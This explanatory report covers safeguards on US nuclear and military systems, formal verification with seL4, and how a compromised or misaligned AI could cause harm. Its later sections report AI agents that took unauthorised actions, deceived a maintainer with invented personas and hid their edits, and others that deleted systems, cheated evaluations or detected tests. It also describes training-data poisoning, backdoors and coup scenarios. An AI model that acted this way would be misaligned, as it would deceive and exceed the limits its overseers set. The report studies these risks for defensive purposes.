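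Air gaps are only one of several safeguards on US nuclear forces. The president identifies himself with a code, and commanders then send a coded order to the crews. In an underground launch centre, two officers check the order against codes in their safe and turn their keys together. A normal launch of a Minuteman III, the long-range missile the United States keeps in silos, also requires a second centre to do the same.

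| Safeguard | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from outside networks | Attackers who can only work remotely | Malware on drives, maintenance equipment or new parts |
| Old or unusual hardware | Common malware, and attackers who don't know the design | Worn-out parts, and attackers who have studied the design |
| Two-person rules | One disloyal or mistaken officer | A false order or warning that deceives both officers |
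| Coded locks | Thieves, and crews acting without authority | Theft of the codes, or failure to deliver them in time |

ESET found that every tool attacked Windows, which suggests that unusual hardware helps against most malware. But Stuxnet reached unusual hardware through the ordinary Windows computers that engineers used to program it, and the maintenance computers that nuclear forces use might offer a similar route.

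Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and later a scholar of nuclear command, described a more basic weakness in *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), a New York Times essay reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat. He wrote that the missiles fire when they receive the right short stream of computer code and are "indifferent about the code's source". Code signing has the same weakness, because a system that checks only the signature will accept code from anyone who has the signing key.

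### The Warren outage

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the US total. "Nobody could see nothing," an officer recalled in VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*.

The 50 missiles belonged to one squadron with five launch centres. Each centre normally looks after ten missiles, but buried cables connect every centre to all 50. The centres take turns sending the electronic queries that check each missile's condition, so that they don't interrupt one another. Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, an Air Force spokesman, said that one centre "didn't wait to take its turn" that morning (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). Its messages collided with those from the other centres and jammed the system. Thomas compared the result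 to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

Air Force investigators traced the fault to a replacement circuit card that sat an eighth of an inch (about three millimetres) out of its slot. They noted that the same thing had happened in 1998 and that the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations from that incident. One was to lay a straightedge across the tops of the cards after any replacement to check that they were level. The investigators wrote that this check "may have prevented the situation completely" (quoted in Burns, 2013, *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*).

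The crews took about 45 minutes to find and isolate the problem. They switched control of all 50 missiles to a single centre, then brought back the other centres except the faulty one. Meanwhile, security forces spent several hours visiting all 50 silos to check for tampering.

Accounts differ on how much control the Air Force had lost. Blair wrote that the underground crews could not have fired the missiles on the president's orders, or known whether an enemy was trying to launch them. The Air Force insisted that it never lost the ability to launch (The Washington Times, 2010). Both accounts can be correct, because even with the underground crews cut off, the president could still have ordered a launch through the Air Force's airborne launch centre, an aircraft that can send launch commands to the silos by radio.

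Accounts differ on whether the crews could still monitor the missiles' security. An Air Force spokesman said they could throughout the outage. But Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) quotes the journalist Marc Ambinder, who reported that the outage had also affected security systems built into the silos. Thomas acknowledged that the crews had received "unverifiable info", and the decision to inspect every site suggests that the Air Force did not fully trust its instruments.

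Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that John Noonan, a former missile officer at Warren, called the outage "a very serious reliability issue". In 300 day-long shifts, he had lost contact with a single missile only three or four times. The outage affected fifty missiles at once because they shared a communications system. Bad updates can cause the same kind of common-mode failure.

There was no sign of an attack, but President Obama ordered a search for similar weaknesses. According to Blair, who cited officials involved, the investigators found that the silos had internet connections through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems. Repairs would have taken days or weeks. If he was right, the Air Force learned of these connections only because a badly fitted card had prompted the search. Blair's account is the main public source for this, and he did not explain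 how the connections worked.

### Is old technology safer?

Until 2019, a network that carries orders to US nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks and a computer design from the 1970s. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, the officer in charge of it, argued that its age made it secure because nobody can hack a device that has no internet address. The controllers at Natanz were sabotaged even though they were not on the internet. But an old system with few functions does have some protection, because it has less code in which to hide something and fewer people send it updates.

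Old equipment has its own dangers, though. Manufacturers stop making parts, and the technicians who understand the machines retire. VICE News put the cost of refurbishing the Minuteman III over 15 years at more than $7 billion. The Air Force is developing a replacement, Sentinel, but it is years late. GAO reported in September 2025 that the Minuteman III might have to stay in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. Congress has made it harder to retire the old missiles early. For years it had barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400, and the defence act for fiscal 2026 wrote that minimum into the permanent US Code, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*.

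Sentinel will have digital controls and a new communications network, and the military is also replacing its warning satellites and airborne command posts. The new equipment could prevent some old failures, since a modern computer can report a loose card and modern encryption can make forged messages easier to reject. But it also adds much more software, some of it from commercial suppliers, and that software will need patches for decades. Blair complained in 2017 that the United States already lacked adequate control over the supply chain for nuclear components. An air gap does not protect against malicious code that is already in a part when it arrives, or a flaw that is already in an AI model when technicians install it.

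In 2017 a study group convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to prevent nuclear attacks, examined four ways hackers could contribute to a nuclear disaster: causing a false warning of attack, breaking communications during a crisis, planting malicious code through the supply chain, or helping thieves steal a weapon. Old launch computers offer little protection against a false warning if the sensors that feed them are new and well connected. Beyza Unal, who studied the subject at the London think tank Chatham House, warned that the US early-warning system might receive unreliable or compromised information (Government Executive, *As America’s Nukes and Sensors Get More Connected*, 2018).

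No hacker is publicly known to have taken control of a nuclear weapon, whereas faulty hardware has repeatedly disrupted nuclear command. The comparison is not a fair test, because governments would probably keep a serious intrusion secret, but it is still a reason not to keep old machines simply because they are old. Old machines are hard to attack because they have few connections and do few things. Designers could give new machines the same qualities if they are willing to leave out convenient features.

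### Laws and promises on human control

A separate worry is that armed forces will let AI take part in nuclear decisions. In December 2024 Congress included a statement of policy in the defence act for fiscal 2025 that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The statement sets no technical standard or penalty. It covers how the military carries out the president's decision, but does not address how much AI may contribute to making it.

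A month earlier, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries' leaders had agreed on this. The statement was political. It did not define human control or provide for inspections, and neither country could easily prove that it was complying. It is useful because a Chinese or American official who proposed automating a launch would now have to argue against their own president's position.

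Laws and policies since then have mostly concerned military AI in general. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that the defence act for fiscal 2026 has a subtitle on AI. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum promised faster military adoption of AI without a break in the chain of command. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) objected in its headline that the software did not yet reflect the promise.

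Even a rule that only a person may order a launch would not protect that person from bad information. Blair estimates that a president would have three to six minutes to respond to an apparent nuclear attack. If software had filtered the sensor data, ranked the threats and drafted the options, the president would formally decide but would have little chance to find a mistake.

The armed forces have guarded against false orders and false warnings before by requiring confirmation from a second source. In the 1990s the Pentagon discovered that hackers might have been able to take over a Navy radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines. According to Blair, the Navy changed its procedures so that crews would never accept an unexpected launch order without verifying it another way. In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip produced warnings that thousands of Soviet missiles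 were on their way. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert.

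## Separation inside the machine: DARPA's hack-resistant helicopter

An air gap keeps outsiders off a network, but malware that crosses it on a USB drive may be able to reach everything on the computer it infects. Engineers can limit the damage by building barriers between programs on the same computer. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon, tested such barriers in February 2017 by staging a cyberattack on a helicopter in flight with a pilot on board.

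### How a small kernel keeps programs apart

Every operating system has a kernel, the core program that controls the computer's memory and processor and how other programs may use them. An intruder who takes over the kernel controls the whole machine. The Linux kernel has millions of lines of code, any of which may contain a flaw. A microkernel is much smaller because it does only a few essential jobs and leaves the rest, such as managing files, to ordinary programs. The helicopter used seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of C code developed by researchers in Australia.

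Programs on seL4 need a "capability" for everything they use. A capability refers to one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and specifies what the program may do with it. Suppose a camera program's only link to the rest of the system is a capability to send messages to the navigation program. An attacker who takes over the camera program can send false messages, but cannot read the navigation program's memory, change its code or use the radio.

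These barriers are only as reliable as the kernel's code, so seL4's developers used formal verification. They wrote a specification, a precise mathematical description of what the kernel should do, and proved that the code never deviates from it. A computer checked each step. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases that testers try, a proof covers every case within its assumptions. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) published what they believed was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. Later proofs showed that seL4 stops programs from changing or learning one another's data without permission.

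The seL4 project says that in more than 15 years nobody has found a case where the verified code departs from its specification. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel.

### Rebuilding the helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) began in 2012. Its aircraft project had a budget of $18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld. The team started with a hobbyist's quadcopter and moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter nearly ten metres long that can fly itself.

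DARPA first had a red team of professional hackers attack the original helicopter. Boeing's engineers were confident that it was immune, according to DARPA's official case study, *HACMS*. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) reported in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team broke in within an hour through faults in components from other suppliers. The hackers could have crashed the helicopter or flown it wherever they liked.

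The Little Bird has a flight computer, which flies the helicopter, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. The original mission software was a single application of 87,000 lines running on Linux, so a break-in anywhere exposed all of it.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, describes how Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter's software. They began by running the old software unchanged on top of seL4 in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. This did not make it safer, but it let them split the software into partitions that could communicate only through narrow channels. They then rewrote the most important parts, including those handling encryption and commands from the ground, in a programming language that prevents common memory errors. They left the camera software, which they expected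 to have flaws, on Linux in its own partition.

The flight computer kept a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. The team accepted this because outsiders could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer.

### What the hackers could reach

The red team received the source code, the finished programs and all the design documents, and had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter. When its first attempts failed, DARPA gave it full control of the camera's partition, as if it had already broken in there. The team could do anything with the camera software, including sending false data to the program that managed the mission, though that program checked the data it received. The team could not get out of the partition, take over the encryption or send its own commands to the flight computer.

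The team then repeated the test in the air near Mesa, Arizona, with two attacks. In one, a compromised maintenance device in the helicopter's USB port released a virus that tried to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. In the other, which imitated tampering by a supplier, malicious camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into airspace that was off-limits for the test. The camera was a realistic way in because it can guide the aircraft, for example by fixing on a point on the ground for the helicopter to circle, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017).

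Both attacks failed to affect the flight. The helicopter completed its route on its own, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. (DARPA's account mentions two pilots, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.)

A wider group of hackers tried to break into the quadcopter in August 2021 at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. In a demonstration with its original software, attackers got in through the camera, replaced the encryption keys and flew the drone to their own base. Nobody managed to take over the protected version, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

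The red team's final report said the rebuilt aircraft resisted most attacks "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". The result is impressive because testers have often taken over other US weapons within days, with much less help. Still, six weeks is short compared with the years a hostile state could spend.

The tests also excluded some kinds of attack. The designers knew they could not prevent radio jamming, so they required only that the aircraft follow its lost-link behaviour, the actions its programmers set for a loss of contact. They also assumed that an authorised operator may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues acknowledged that there was no straightforward defence against someone who takes over an operator's identity. The Viasat attackers used a working login in much this way, and seL4 would not have stopped them from sending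 commands the login allowed.

Partitions can keep a malicious update to one component from compromising the others, as the camera attack showed. They do not protect the aircraft if the update replaces the kernel or changes the permissions between partitions, so whoever can sign an update to the whole system still controls the aircraft.

### What the proof covers

The proof establishes that seL4's code matches its specification, provided that several assumptions hold. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, including these:

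| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The hardware works correctly | Someone tampers with a chip, or a cosmic ray changes the memory |
| About 340 lines of low-level assembly code are correct | A mistake there breaks the kernel's control of the hardware |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code load the kernel properly | The kernel starts in a state that the proof does not cover |
| Devices with direct access to memory behave properly | A faulty device overwrites the kernel |
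| Secrets can leak only through channels in the mathematical model | A program works out a secret from how long another program takes |

The specification must also describe what people actually want. If it allows something dangerous, code that matches it perfectly will do the dangerous thing.

The permissions between programs have to be safe too. If an engineer gives the camera software permission to command the flight computer, seL4 will correctly allow it. A system like the helicopter's has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many to set up reliably by hand, so the developers built tools to generate the settings from a design diagram. They proved much of this process correct but acknowledged that the link to the security of the whole system was still informal. DARPA therefore overstates when it says that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in their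 partition.

In 2018 the full set of proofs applied only to one family of ARM processors, but the Little Bird's original mission computer used an x86 processor. If Boeing kept that processor, the proofs did not fully cover the kernel used in flight.

### A neural network in a partition

The proofs about seL4 hold no matter what programs run on it, even hostile ones, so they don't show whether those programs work well. For example, a neural network that mistakes a school for a barracks will still do so when it runs on seL4.

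Formally verifying the network itself would not easily solve this. Engineers could prove that the software does the network's arithmetic correctly, but the mistake would come from the weights set in training. To prove that the network recognises schools, they would need a mathematical definition of which images show a school, and nobody has one.

The kernel can limit what the network may command. Collins Aerospace (2025) has run its drone autonomy software unmodified in a partition on seL4, which lets engineers control everything that enters or leaves the partition. They can prevent the network from firing weapons by giving it no channel to them. They can also place a small program between the autonomy software and the autopilot to reject any route outside an approved area. This program only has to compare coordinates with a boundary, so it can be simple enough to verify even if the network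 is not.

Such limits work best for rules that a simple program can check. If a network chooses targets inside the approved area, the checker cannot distinguish a good choice from a bad one. It could compare targets with a list of protected buildings, but the list may be as outdated as the intelligence behind the strike on the school in Minab. The kernel also cannot prevent harm when a network advises people instead of commanding a machine, because an officer may act on the network's bad advice.

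### Slow adoption

DARPA has since used the HACMS tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. But in early 2025, eight years after the helicopter test, its officials were still urging Pentagon managers to use unused tools. *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reports that adoption had been "limited". Kathleen Fisher, who ran DARPA's software office, blamed a "learned helplessness" in which officials assume they cannot prevent software flaws and pay billions of dollars to fix them afterwards.

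DARPA responded with a programme that shares the cost of trying the tools on weapons already in service. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced in June that the Air Force had chosen the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, as the first. The project should last about two years and measure how much time, money and expertise the tools require. DARPA hopes they will also shorten testing, which can take 12 to 18 months for a typical upgrade to an older weapon. The Air Force picked the Reaper partly because it presented fewer technical and cultural obstacles than other weapons, so success with it would not show that the tools suit more difficult weapons.

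DARPA also plans smaller 18-month projects in which red teams attack the weapons before and after engineers apply the tools, according to its *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* page. These tests would provide better evidence than the number of programmes that adopt the tools, because they would measure whether the weapons became harder to hack.

In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 kernel's proofs, completed the proof that the kernel isolates programs on 64-bit ARM processors. In June it had finished the main correctness proof for a version that can run critical and less critical tasks together on a RISC-V processor. DARPA is funding work to extend that proof to 64-bit ARM.

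### AI and the cost of proof

The main objection to formal verification has long been the amount of work it takes. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for roughly 10,000 lines of code, and a modern weapon can have millions of lines. HACMS reduced the work by verifying only the most important parts and isolating the rest. In 2026, AI also greatly reduced the work needed to produce the proofs.

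In September 2026 two MIT computer scientists published a proof about xv6, a small teaching kernel, and revised the proof in October. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how agents based on Anthropic's Claude helped them write 1.6 million lines of proof in 102 days, during which they spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions. The work uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel's 6,657 lines. Even if both worked every day, the project took little more than half a person-year, so they verified over twenty times as much code per person-year as the seL4 team.

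The comparison somewhat exaggerates AI's contribution. The seL4 team had to develop many of its methods as it went, and its later proofs cover leaks between programs, which the xv6 proof does not. However, the xv6 proof includes the start-up and assembly code that seL4's proof assumes is correct. The two xv6 authors had also worked on verified software before, and their instructions to the AI were about three times as long as their paper. A weapons contractor without such experts would probably take longer.

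Even so, the effort of writing proofs is now a much weaker reason to leave a weapon's most important code unverified. Proofs that take less work to write could also help with frequent updates, since engineers have to revise a proof whenever they change the code it covers. A separate program checks every step of the proof, so engineers don't have to trust the AI that writes it, but they still have to read the final theorem and its assumptions carefully.

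Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the hardest part of verification is now deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, but the xv6 proof supports their point. One of its results is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the computer can print only those words or an error message. A computer that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, and only running the system confirmed that it produced any output. Similarly, engineers who prove that a drone never leaves its approved area would have to prove separately that it obeys an order to return.

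## What a compromised or misaligned AI could do through these routes

In the cases so far, people such as the Viasat attackers, or ordinary faults such as a badly fitted circuit card in Wyoming, caused the loss of control. An AI that was compromised, or misaligned by its training, could also cause it. AI already finds flaws in software, writes code and sorts intelligence for commanders. A verified kernel can confine a neural network to the commands its designers allow, but few weapons have one.

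To do serious military harm, the AI would need access to a weapon, or to software or data bound for one. It would also need to be able to change what the weapon does, go unnoticed until the change took effect, and cause the harm before people could regain control. How hard these conditions are to meet depends on where the AI is.

| Position of the AI | Access it needs | Ability it needs | What it must conceal |
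|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | A way into a network that leads to the weapon or its supplier | Finding and exploiting flaws, then operating unfamiliar equipment | Its presence on the network |
| Author of code for an update | A part in writing the weapon's software or a component it uses | Writing a harmful change that works in the finished system | The purpose of code that people will review and test |
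| Component of a weapon or command system | Only what its users give it | Recognising when to behave differently | The difference between its behaviour in tests and in use |

Researchers have tested parts of this argument on simulated company networks, small language models and hacking exercises. None of these experiments tested a weapon, so their implications for weapons are inferred.

### Attacking from outside

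The strongest public evidence that an AI can break into a protected network on its own comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. The builders did not plant a weakness for the models to find, although the institute's earlier test networks had one. Specialists also reviewed the security of the network's design, according to the abstract of the institute's full report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

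OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its attempts. Its median attempt lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. It was only in April that the institute reported the first model able to take over a small, weakly defended network.

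The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions of the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results show that these models can find a way through a well-built network, but not that they can do it unnoticed. A real security team would have had about 15 hours to notice the median attack.

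AI models still fail against some targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests of the model on real software and hardware. Its success rate on hard challenges was 39 percent, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A model can meet that definition and still fail against the best-protected systems.

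These tests are more relevant to attacks on a weapon's suppliers than to attacks on the weapon itself. Manufacturers and satellite operators run company networks like the one the institute simulated, and an intruder there may be able to reach every device the supplier serves. A weapon's own computers are less familiar, and a model would have little public information about them to learn from. That is only a modest protection, because GAO's 2018 review described test teams that took over weapons with fairly basic techniques, though they had more inside information than an enemy would have.

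An air gap would stop an outside AI from steering an attack, as it stopped Stuxnet's developers from steering theirs. AI could greatly reduce the work of writing a program that acts alone, but it could obtain the plans of a closed site only if someone had stored them where it could reach them.

Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems that their testers did not mean them to attack, during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. The models mostly used basic means. In one evaluation, an agent tried to get its own code into other people's software.

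### Writing part of an update

An AI that helps write a weapon's software gets access from its users, so it does not have to break in. Even an AI with no connection to the manufacturer could contribute to the open-source components that many weapons contain.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute gave to seven models in July 2026, running it 122 times. The models could use the internet, and the institute had turned off their developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, AI agents (models that work through many steps by themselves) took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

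In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to complete the exercise it had been set, and in some runs its instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty instructions explain only part of the behavior. The institute could not tell how far the agent had treated the outside world as part of a fictional exercise. If the maintainer had accepted the code, any product that installed the new version would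 have included it.

The agent failed to hide its activity. Besides the maintainer's refusal, its unusual network traffic set off a security alarm three days after the behaviour began, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. But the institute acknowledged that in several cases the agent was only narrowly stopped, that this had depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models, though only in simulations, according to a summary from the AI Security Institute.

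A coding agent at a defence contractor would have advantages that this one lacked. Its colleagues would expect contributions from it, so it would not need to invent supporters. If it wrote a large share of the code, human reviewers would have less time for each change. Several contractors might also use the same model, so a flaw it tended to introduce could appear in weapons that share no parts.

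The military's own tests could still catch a harmful change before anyone loaded it. But they are better at finding faults that appear in ordinary use than functions that stay inactive until a particular moment.

### Inside an isolated system

Technicians with permission to install an AI model on a classified network carry its weights across the air gap as a file. A valid digital signature on that file does not protect against a flaw introduced during training.

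Scanning a model's file does not show whether the model will misbehave. Ordinary malware contains instructions that an expert can in principle find and read, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers acting together, and no single number holds a harmful instruction that a technician could delete. The model can also misbehave without any contact with an outsider, because the situation that triggers the behaviour can arise in its normal work. For example, a model that sorts intelligence could encounter the trigger in the outside material it reads all day, some of which the enemy wrote.

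Unlike Stuxnet, a capable model could respond to situations nobody had foreseen, so isolation would hinder it less. Isolation can also make a flaw in the model harder to find, because the developer cannot see what the model does.

Someone outside the developer could plant such a flaw by poisoning, or slipping altered documents into the text a model learns from. The aim is usually to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, and would therefore need more documents to poison larger models, which learn from more text.

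Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the training text, each designed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size. The altered documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest models learned from about 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share was therefore

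250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent.

Without the trigger, the models wrote normally, so a tester who did not know the trigger would probably have noticed nothing.

This falls far short of sabotaging a weapon. The models were much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and users would soon stop trusting a command system that produced gibberish. In another experiment, researchers planted a hidden switch from English to German, which gradually weakened as they continued training on clean text. A military model goes through a lot of later training, which might weaken a planted behaviour in the same way.

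In another experiment, more relevant to military use, Souly and colleagues gave an existing model additional training to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The model followed this safety rule in ordinary tests and broke it when the trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. An insider at the developer could try something similar with far more control over the training than an outsider has.

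### When a model passes its tests

Armed forces judge a model mainly by testing its behaviour, but two findings from 2026 show why a good result may be misleading.

In July the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that cheats reaches the goal by a route the testers did not intend, so its score may not measure the intended skill. Cheating does not prove that a model has a hidden aim, but a military that chose a model for its scores might discover in combat that the model had learned a way around the test.

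A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In April, the institute placed an open-source agent in an isolated test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still named the institute and identified one of its human operators. A simulated battle would probably contain similar clues, such as invented unit names or sensor data that are too clean. OpenAI cautioned in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

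In the July incident, misbehaviour also spread from one agent to others. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. The count of 19 unauthorised actions is harder to interpret as a result, because many were part of one connected effort rather than independent failures. The incident is also a reason for caution about command platforms where several agents share files and messages, since one agent's improper shortcut could become an instruction to the next, even on an isolated network.

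### Seized robots, weaker oversight and smaller wars

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, contains the most detailed scenario of AI taking weapons away from lawful control. The paper is mainly about people who would use AI to seize power. In its scenario, a company head orders an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models help build their successors and pass the loyalty on, until one version controls military robots. The robots pass their security tests and carry out a coup after the military deploys them.

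In another version, plotters use an AI with exceptional hacking skills to seize robots the military already has. They might not need many, since Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

In a third scenario, a military hurries to buy robots to replace soldiers during a crisis, and their developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused, even though nobody had hacked them or given them a hidden loyalty. The lawful chain of command would have lost its authority over the robots even though commanders had technical control of every one.

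These scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts, a level Forethought described in April 2025 as far beyond existing systems. AI hacking ability has since moved quickly towards that level. But the coup scenarios also require armed forces to hand over much of their fighting to machines, and even Ukraine's drone units still rely heavily on human pilots. Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models that hide a planted behaviour until a trigger appears. Keeping a complex loyalty intact through several generations of models would be much harder, and no public experiment has demonstrated it.

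Humans might also lose control without any plot to take it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes "institutional compromise", in which an organisation properly installs an AI agent that then goes beyond what its operators intended. As the agent proves useful, people check its work less carefully and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. In the paper's example, from December 2025, an Amazon coding agent received a routine repair task and decided that the most efficient solution was to delete a working system and rebuild it. This caused a 13-hour outage.

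Bollinger and colleagues consider this a nearer danger than an AI that escapes and gathers resources, because existing systems already have the abilities it requires. Their argument fits what happened around Maven, where the software let a small staff process far more targets than before. However, they relied on a literature review and 14 interviews, and they acknowledge that they could not check their methods against a confirmed loss of control because none had occurred. The Amazon agent did damage, but its owners could restore the system and stop the agent from doing it again.

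War makes AI harder to oversee. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether wars not fought between great powers could contribute to losing control of advanced AI. A country short of time and soldiers might deploy a system before testing it properly. As a long war exhausted its officials and officers, the country might hand their intelligence and planning work to AI. With many different AI systems operating in the confusion of battle, people would struggle to notice that one was misbehaving or to identify which one.

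Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and do not estimate its probability. Armies also have a strong reason to avoid unpredictable weapons, which can kill their own soldiers. The argument applies only if smaller powers can get highly capable AI, which is becoming easier. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading models with freely available weights matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

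### The same mistake in every unit

The defence analyst Paul Scharre has argued that autonomous weapons create a particular danger of common-mode failure. Copies of one program are likely to make the same mistake together, whereas soldiers given the same confusing situation will make different mistakes, and some will hesitate. If a human crew mistakes a friendly aircraft for a hostile one, one battery may fire, but if the error is in software that every battery uses, all those that see the aircraft may fire before anyone understands what is happening.

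A flaw in a model's weights is present in each copy from the start, so nobody has to spread it. This multiplies the harm from each of the three routes. The flaw does not have to be deliberate, as the Patriot's clock error showed.

However, armed forces keep several generations of weapons from many manufacturers, with different hardware and software versions. A fault in the software of one type of fighter will leave most of the air force unaffected. This variety is one reason a single AI is very unlikely to seize control of an entire military.

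Having varied equipment gives less protection when different weapons share a service. Tanks, drones and artillery from different companies may take their targets from one command platform, use the same satellite network or receive reports summarised by the same model. As forces connect old weapons to such systems, their varied equipment may come to receive the same information.

### Fuel, isolation and human saboteurs

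An autonomous weapon beyond human control would still depend on people for fuel, ammunition and maintenance, as Dubber and Lazar (2025) point out in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident, because it would run out of supplies before it could do catastrophic damage. The F-35 supports their argument, since its owners struggle to keep it flying even with the full cooperation of its suppliers.

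Supplies limit how long a weapon can fight more than they limit its first attack. A warship or missile battery on duty already carries ammunition, and a few missiles fired at the wrong target could start a war that people would then continue. Dubber and Lazar's own reply is that a hacking agent needs no fuel or ammunition and can copy itself, so it avoids the supply problems that would stop a rogue tank. It still needs computers to run on, which defenders can disconnect if they find them. Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

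Much military equipment is offline, which makes a coordinated takeover harder still. An AI that had entered one isolated system could not easily direct another, and an outsider could not correct its mistakes. This protection is weakest when the equipment receives new software, data or a new model. A planted flaw could enter then and remain dormant. But it could respond only to what that system could observe, so coordinating many isolated units would require a signal they could all receive or a plan fixed in advance.

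Many security officials would say that human attackers are the more likely danger, and the record supports them. Insiders and foreign intelligence services have repeatedly entered military systems, but no public case shows an AI sabotaging a weapon for its own aims. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a rise since September in attacks by people using AI, though the agency said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

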